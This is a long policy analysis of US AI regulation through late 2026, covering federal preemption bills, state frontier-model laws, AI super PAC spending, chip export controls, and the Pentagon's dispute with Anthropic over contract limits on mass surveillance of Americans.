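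The sponsors rewrote the AI safety part over seven weeks and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The revised bill would preempt less state law, require independent audits, and have developers report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed it, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption clause and pointed out that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report violations.

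As with the KIDS Act, the sponsors narrowed preemption and strengthened other provisions at the same time, so it is unclear which change persuaded the group.

### Children's safety as the price

In June, the White House was negotiating a different trade with senators, which would block state AI laws for three years in return for three online safety measures, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by Axios. The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness, and a requirement to verify users' ages.

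Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, led the drafting. Her positions were more consistent than they appear, because in 2025 she had objected that the moratorium would leave children and performers unprotected, and the new package would have given both groups federal protection.

The package gave free speech groups, which dislike age checks and the Kids Online Safety Act, a reason to oppose preemption too. Combining two contested subjects can win votes from people who care mainly about one, but it also brings together the opponents of both. The House went ahead that month with the KIDS Act, which leaves stricter state laws in place, and Congress has not passed the White House's package.

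### Where things stand in December 2026

Pressure on Congress grew in September after AI companies warned about the national security risks of their most advanced models. Speaker Mike Johnson responded that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and Trump called the fears a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cantwell, who had held out for stronger enforcement in ADPPA, also opposed letting a federal AI standard preempt state laws if it was too weak.

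Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in the Senate. By late September their talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the midterms concerned consumers' electricity bills.

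Trump's position has become less clear since then. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. If he holds the second view, he could veto any AI rules the next Congress passes.

The FRONTIER Act remains in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, so its sponsors are still looking for support (Targeted News Service). The bill will expire on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that House Democrats were already planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state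 laws to keep differing after the election but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

### What did become law

By 2026, while Congress debated AI rules, states had passed laws on discrimination, deepfakes, chatbots, and software that sets prices and rents, according to Pluribus News. The state laws on the most advanced models are closest to what Congress has been considering.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | June 2026 federal draft |
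|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Revised as the FRONTIER Act; in committee |
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
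| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per day |

Both state laws are weaker than earlier bills. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to liability for catastrophic harm. New York's legislature passed a version that would have barred releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. Much the same thing happened to Vermont's broad privacy bill.

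SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very large developers, one of which, Anthropic, endorsed the bill. Colorado's law, by contrast, would have applied to banks, hospitals, landlords and employers that used AI for important decisions. Those businesses are spread across the state, and legislators hear from them directly, which helps explain why Colorado postponed its law and then moved to replace it. The federal lawsuit added to the pressure from these businesses. In Vermont, retailers similarly helped defeat the 2024 privacy bill.

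Congress has passed one notable law on harm from AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, the Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House approved it 409 to 2. It was the only enacted law on Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) in August, though the tracker covers only selected subjects.

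Some digital rights groups warned that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to remove lawful images too, since checking a complaint takes longer than deleting a picture. But nobody defended the trade in these images, and most legitimate AI companies lost nothing from the ban.

### Chips as a harder test

Federal limits on China's access to advanced chips resemble the limits on selling personal data to foreign adversaries. Congress provided the legal authority in a 2018 law that it passed as part of a defense bill, and the Commerce Department has required licenses for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Like the Justice Department's data rule, the chip rules stayed in force after the White House changed parties.

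Chip export rules are a better test than the data rules of whether Congress and the agencies will restrict foreign buyers when a powerful American company objects. Few American data brokers depended on sales to China, whereas Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, had a large business there.

The evidence so far is mixed. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. That same month Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers give American customers priority, out of the defense bill. But the government has also tightened the rules. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

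The debate has now returned to the defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wrote in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that new export limits would harm the American chip industry (Tiahrt (2026)). The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering stricter controls in early December.

### Is AI like data brokerage?

AI companies are much easier to identify than data brokers. More than a billion people use AI products, and a few developers make most of the leading models. Regulators don't need a registry to find those developers. A law can also exempt small businesses with a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does, which avoids one of the best arguments against Vermont's privacy bill. But each of the leading developers can afford to fight a law on its own.

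Public concern about AI is weak evidence that AI restrictions will fare better than privacy laws. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 81 percent of American adults were concerned about how companies used their data, but Congress passed no general privacy law. In 2025, Pew found that half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Whether voters choose candidates on the issue matters more, and Smith writes that AI was rarely the leading subject of the 2026 campaign. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members of Congress more willing to regulate by September, but did not find that they would move quickly.

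AI companies and their critics have also put far more money into elections. Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation, is a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. Both totals appear in an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

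Both networks have spent less than they raised. Citation Needed, a project that tracks the money, counts $37.6 million spent by Leading the Future's main committees, and had counted $24.7 million for the Public First network by July. Each network includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so the true totals could be higher.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an Intercept analysis of election records, found that the largest single sum went to one primary. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). Bores lost the primary. For the general election, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million by October 26 and still had $34 million available.

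The money's effect is unclear. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan (2026)) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans lost in many places that year for reasons unrelated to AI. The networks also sometimes helped the same candidate. Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU (2026)), and Public First ran advertisements praising Donalds for apparently opposing federal preemption (Arizona Capitol Times (2026)).

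Supporters of AI rules worry about the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections and got a law on stablecoins the next year. But crypto companies faced little organized money on the other side. With AI, both sides have tens of millions of dollars, and an AI developer is paying for part of the campaign for stricter rules. The AI fight is closer to those in which Leech and colleagues found that the side with more money won only about half the time.

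### When companies ask for limits

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model act as its developers intend. No broker case includes a comparable announcement. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web.

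These offers could help a law pass, since members of Congress who are afraid of hurting the industry can point to its own leaders. They could also make a law less likely. Johnson responded to the warnings in September by saying that companies that want to slow down should do so themselves. The data brokers' experiment with self-regulation lasted only four years.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. OpenAI's proposal depends on rivals agreeing how to measure ability. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that the suggested measure, which scores how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A law would also bind competitors, so even a sincere company has reason to prefer one to a voluntary promise. The better test of these offers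 is therefore whether the companies support a specific bill.

Brockman's position is a reason for caution. He asked for limits on the whole industry and also gave money to a network that opposes many state rules. These actions are consistent if he wants one national standard. But states would lose their power to set their own rules as soon as such a law took effect, while the strength of the federal limits would depend on details that nobody has yet written.

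### Which patterns held

Congress has again protected a particular group of victims and restricted certain foreign buyers, while leaving most of the industry's business alone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the chip rules both fit this pattern, although Nvidia has won back some of its sales to China. The FRONTIER Act would break the pattern because it would impose duties on developers in order to protect everyone.

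States have also kept legislating and left most enforcement to officials. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on the attorney general, although SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. California made a larger exception in October 2025 with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 243 covers one kind of product, as Daniel's Law covers one group of people, so it does not contradict the pattern. Colorado is stronger evidence against the prediction that state laws will keep accumulating. No administration sued to stop the states' broker laws, and a state that expects a federal lawsuit may pass a weaker law or none.

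Rules that rest only on a president's authority have been as easy to undo for AI as for privacy. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term. The December 2025 order and a June 2026 order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models could be revoked in the same way, though this can't be tested until the other party wins the White House.

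The prediction about lawsuits has been less accurate. Congress has refused to override state AI laws, as it has with state privacy laws, but a general right to sue has not been the main demand under discussion. Supporters of state laws have asked for audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and children's safety rules. If Congress preempts state AI laws in return for those, the exchange of preemption for private lawsuits will seem specific to privacy politics. Until a bill passes, nobody knows what concessions would be enough.

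These fights do not test the pattern about police and intelligence agencies, because none of the main bills limits what those agencies buy.

Technology companies spent 2025 and 2026 asking Congress to block state AI laws. The committee chairs, 60-vote rule and crowded calendar that had protected data brokers from federal limits also protected state AI laws from a federal ban, and California and New York wrote theirs in the meantime. This contradicts a common belief about the broker bills, that an industry with money wins whenever Congress fails to act.

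## Government use of AI on purchased data

The main AI bills do not limit what data police and intelligence agencies buy, and they do little to control how agencies analyze it. Limits on that analysis came up instead in a 2026 contract dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department blacklisted the company, and two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could legally do so.

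### From one name to a whole city

Suppose an agency has bought three files covering a city of a million adults: a month of phone locations, web records from advertising auctions, and a broker's purchase histories. An analyst working by hand has to start with a name. To look up Jane Doe, she finds the phone that is usually at Jane's address overnight, uses its advertising ID to find Jane's web records, and matches the address to the purchase file. If that takes two hours, she can profile about 1,000 people a year, and would need 1,000 years to cover the city. The agency therefore has to choose whom to profile, which limits surveillance even without legal restrictions.

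A model could repeat those steps for everyone in the city. At an assumed price of ten cents a person, that would cost $100,000. The agency could then start with a description instead of a name, and ask for a ranked list of, for example, people who went to a certain protest and recently visited an immigration lawyer. Jane could appear on the list even though nobody had ever suspected her of anything.

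Brokers have long used ordinary software to sort nearly every American into segments, and an analyst could already search a location database for every phone near a crime scene. Newer AI models can also process messages, images and browsing logs that older software handled badly, and can answer questions they weren't specifically programmed to answer.

Models also make mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows with the number of people they classify. If 100 people in the city fit the description and the model classifies 99 percent of people correctly, it will find 99 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, and one analyst would need ten years to check all the names by hand.

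Parts of the example are well documented. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency have acknowledged buying commercial data. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in the Anthropic dispute.

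Critics fear that the government could use AI to search a whole city. Open Magazine's commentary *The Claude War* warns that a model could "search millions of lives for patterns", which describes a capability, not a known program. The Pentagon denies wanting such a program. The Defense Intelligence Agency has made few searches of Americans' location records, which suggests some restraint, but the agency set its own limits and could drop them.

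### What the contract allowed

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce those limits, because it could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

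The Pentagon had accepted these terms without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

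Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*). Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The best evidence for that charge came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call. But the court found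 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing largely about the word "lawful". No statute clearly forbids an agency to buy a city's location records and analyze them with an AI model. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would probably permit this, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans could have stopped it. The Pentagon did have reason to dislike the ban's wording, because "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition and the two sides could have disagreed about what it covered.

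### The blacklist and the two rulings

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created mainly to address foreign sabotage, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating the company as a danger in the first threat and as essential to national security in the second.

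Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Other developers objected less. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the press published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI had accepted, because Amodei was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost its government business. Hegseth's January order better shows what the Pentagon wanted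 from every vendor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On August 27 Lin, a federal trial judge in California, ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

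On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the second statute, a 2018 procurement law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority held that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had emphasized that AI models are unpredictable (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is true but applies equally to the models the Pentagon still buys. Their stronger argument was that weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

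CCIA, a technology trade group that had also supported a moratorium on state AI laws, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what could get them excluded. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the petition was still pending on November 20. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

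### Why the limit ended up in a contract

Congress had set no clear rules on the subject. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI and that this was Congress's fault. An agency needs only a willing seller to get data, and brokers have a strong incentive to sell. But to analyze the data with one of the best models, it has to deal with one of a few developers, which routinely attach terms of use to their products. Hegseth's order telling officials to remove those terms then forced a confrontation.

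There is a reasonable case for leaving the limit in contracts. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than a legislator does, and it can set terms in weeks, whereas Congress has spent years on the purchase ban. If the Pentagon dislikes the terms, it can buy from another developer.

That last point is also the main weakness of the arrangement. Even a complete victory in court would only protect Anthropic from punishment. The Pentagon could still give the same work to a company with no such terms, and Jane would be no safer. A developer can also change its terms when it needs revenue or gets a new chief executive. Anthropic also could not have detected a violation of its terms.

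Two groups that want opposite outcomes both object to letting a company decide how the government uses its technology. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical technology should not keep control over lawful military uses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed briefs for Anthropic, but in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) it objects to making Americans' privacy depend on "closed-door contract negotiations." It also notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its product are themselves protected speech. Both groups have a sound point about who should decide. Contract terms are a useful stopgap but a poor substitute for a law.

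### Bills to limit the analysis

Senate Democrats responded with several bills and chose to pursue them through the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Slotkin introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), in March. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used".

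The bill's wording on origin would close the gap for purchased data. The search of Jane's city would be illegal because the agency would have no reason specific to her. An analyst with evidence against her could still look her up, and because the bill does not require a judge to approve that evidence, the department would decide for itself whether it was sufficient. The bill would cover the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which belong to the department, but not the FBI or the immigration agencies, which also buy data.

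| Proposal | Main sponsors | Limit on analyzing Americans' data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | No AI tracking or profiling without a legal basis specific to the person | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand, New York Democrat | No AI analysis or tracking of individual Americans in the country, with two exceptions | Introduced in June 2026 |
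| HALO Act | Adam Schiff, California Democrat | No AI in some cases of mass surveillance | Introduced in 2026 |
| Senate defense bill | Chris Coons and Jack Reed, Democrats | Less specific than the other Democratic bills | Cleared committee in June 2026 |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Members of both parties | No buying Americans' data from brokers; warrants for Section 702 searches | Pending |

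Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill makes exceptions for cybersecurity and force protection, meaning the safety of troops and bases, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The force protection exception could grow, since an agency might say that it needed to analyze everyone who lives near a base. Schiff's bill, described in Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*, deals mostly with autonomous weapons. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that another June bill would also apply its limits when the Pentagon supports other agencies, which would matter if the military ran a search for immigration officers.

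The Government Surveillance Reform Act would keep purchased data away from agencies and their AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) supports the bill as a check on warrantless AI analysis of Americans' messages and notes its exceptions for emergencies.

Shortly before the Senate Armed Services Committee met in June, Slotkin said she expected the defense bill's starting text to include her proposal, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The Republican majority accepted limits, but Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee mostly followed the Coons and Reed bill. That bill places an outright ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment"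 over force, which Pentagon policy already required. Its protections against domestic surveillance are weaker than those in the other Democratic bills. The House version mainly tells the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI.

Congress had not finished the defense bill in early December. The separate bills will expire on January 3.

### Exemptions in the AI laws

The AI laws that have passed would not fill the gap in regulating government use of AI on purchased data. California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. Colorado's 2024 law exempted most work under Defense Department contracts, unless the AI system helped decide who got a job or a home. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective,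 or intelligence activity" by police and intelligence agencies.

Removing these clauses would change little for Jane. SB 53 deals with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, so it would not cover surveillance anyway, and a state cannot control what the NSA does. The main duties in the FRONTIER Act, the pending federal bill, fall on developers, not on the agencies that use their models. But the California and federal exemptions have the same weakness as the Pentagon's contract clause. They protect whatever is lawful, and Congress has not made it unlawful to buy and analyze data on Jane's movements.

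### Does the pattern from data purchases hold?

So far, limits on government use of AI are following the same course as limits on buying data. Congress has rejected or ignored limits on buying data when agencies opposed them, and supporters' best chances have come from bills the agencies needed. The AI limits are moving only inside the defense bill, where the part on Americans' data has become vaguer while the rule on nuclear launches has stayed firm. If Slotkin's clause got into the final text, that would still fit the pattern, because the Pentagon needs the bill. A separate law against AI analysis of purchased data would be a departure from it.

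The politics of AI limits differ from those of the purchase ban in two ways. First, RELX, a data supplier, lobbied against the purchase ban, while Anthropic, an AI supplier, lost government business to keep a limit in place, which led to a public fight that data purchases never had. Second, the new bills on military AI come mainly from Democrats, whereas the purchase ban passed the House with help from the Republican right. Thom Tillis, the one Republican senator who had voted to keep the AI moratorium, called the administration's treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric", but he is retiring. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so a stricter surveillance clause should have a better chance in the next defense bill, although Trump could veto it.
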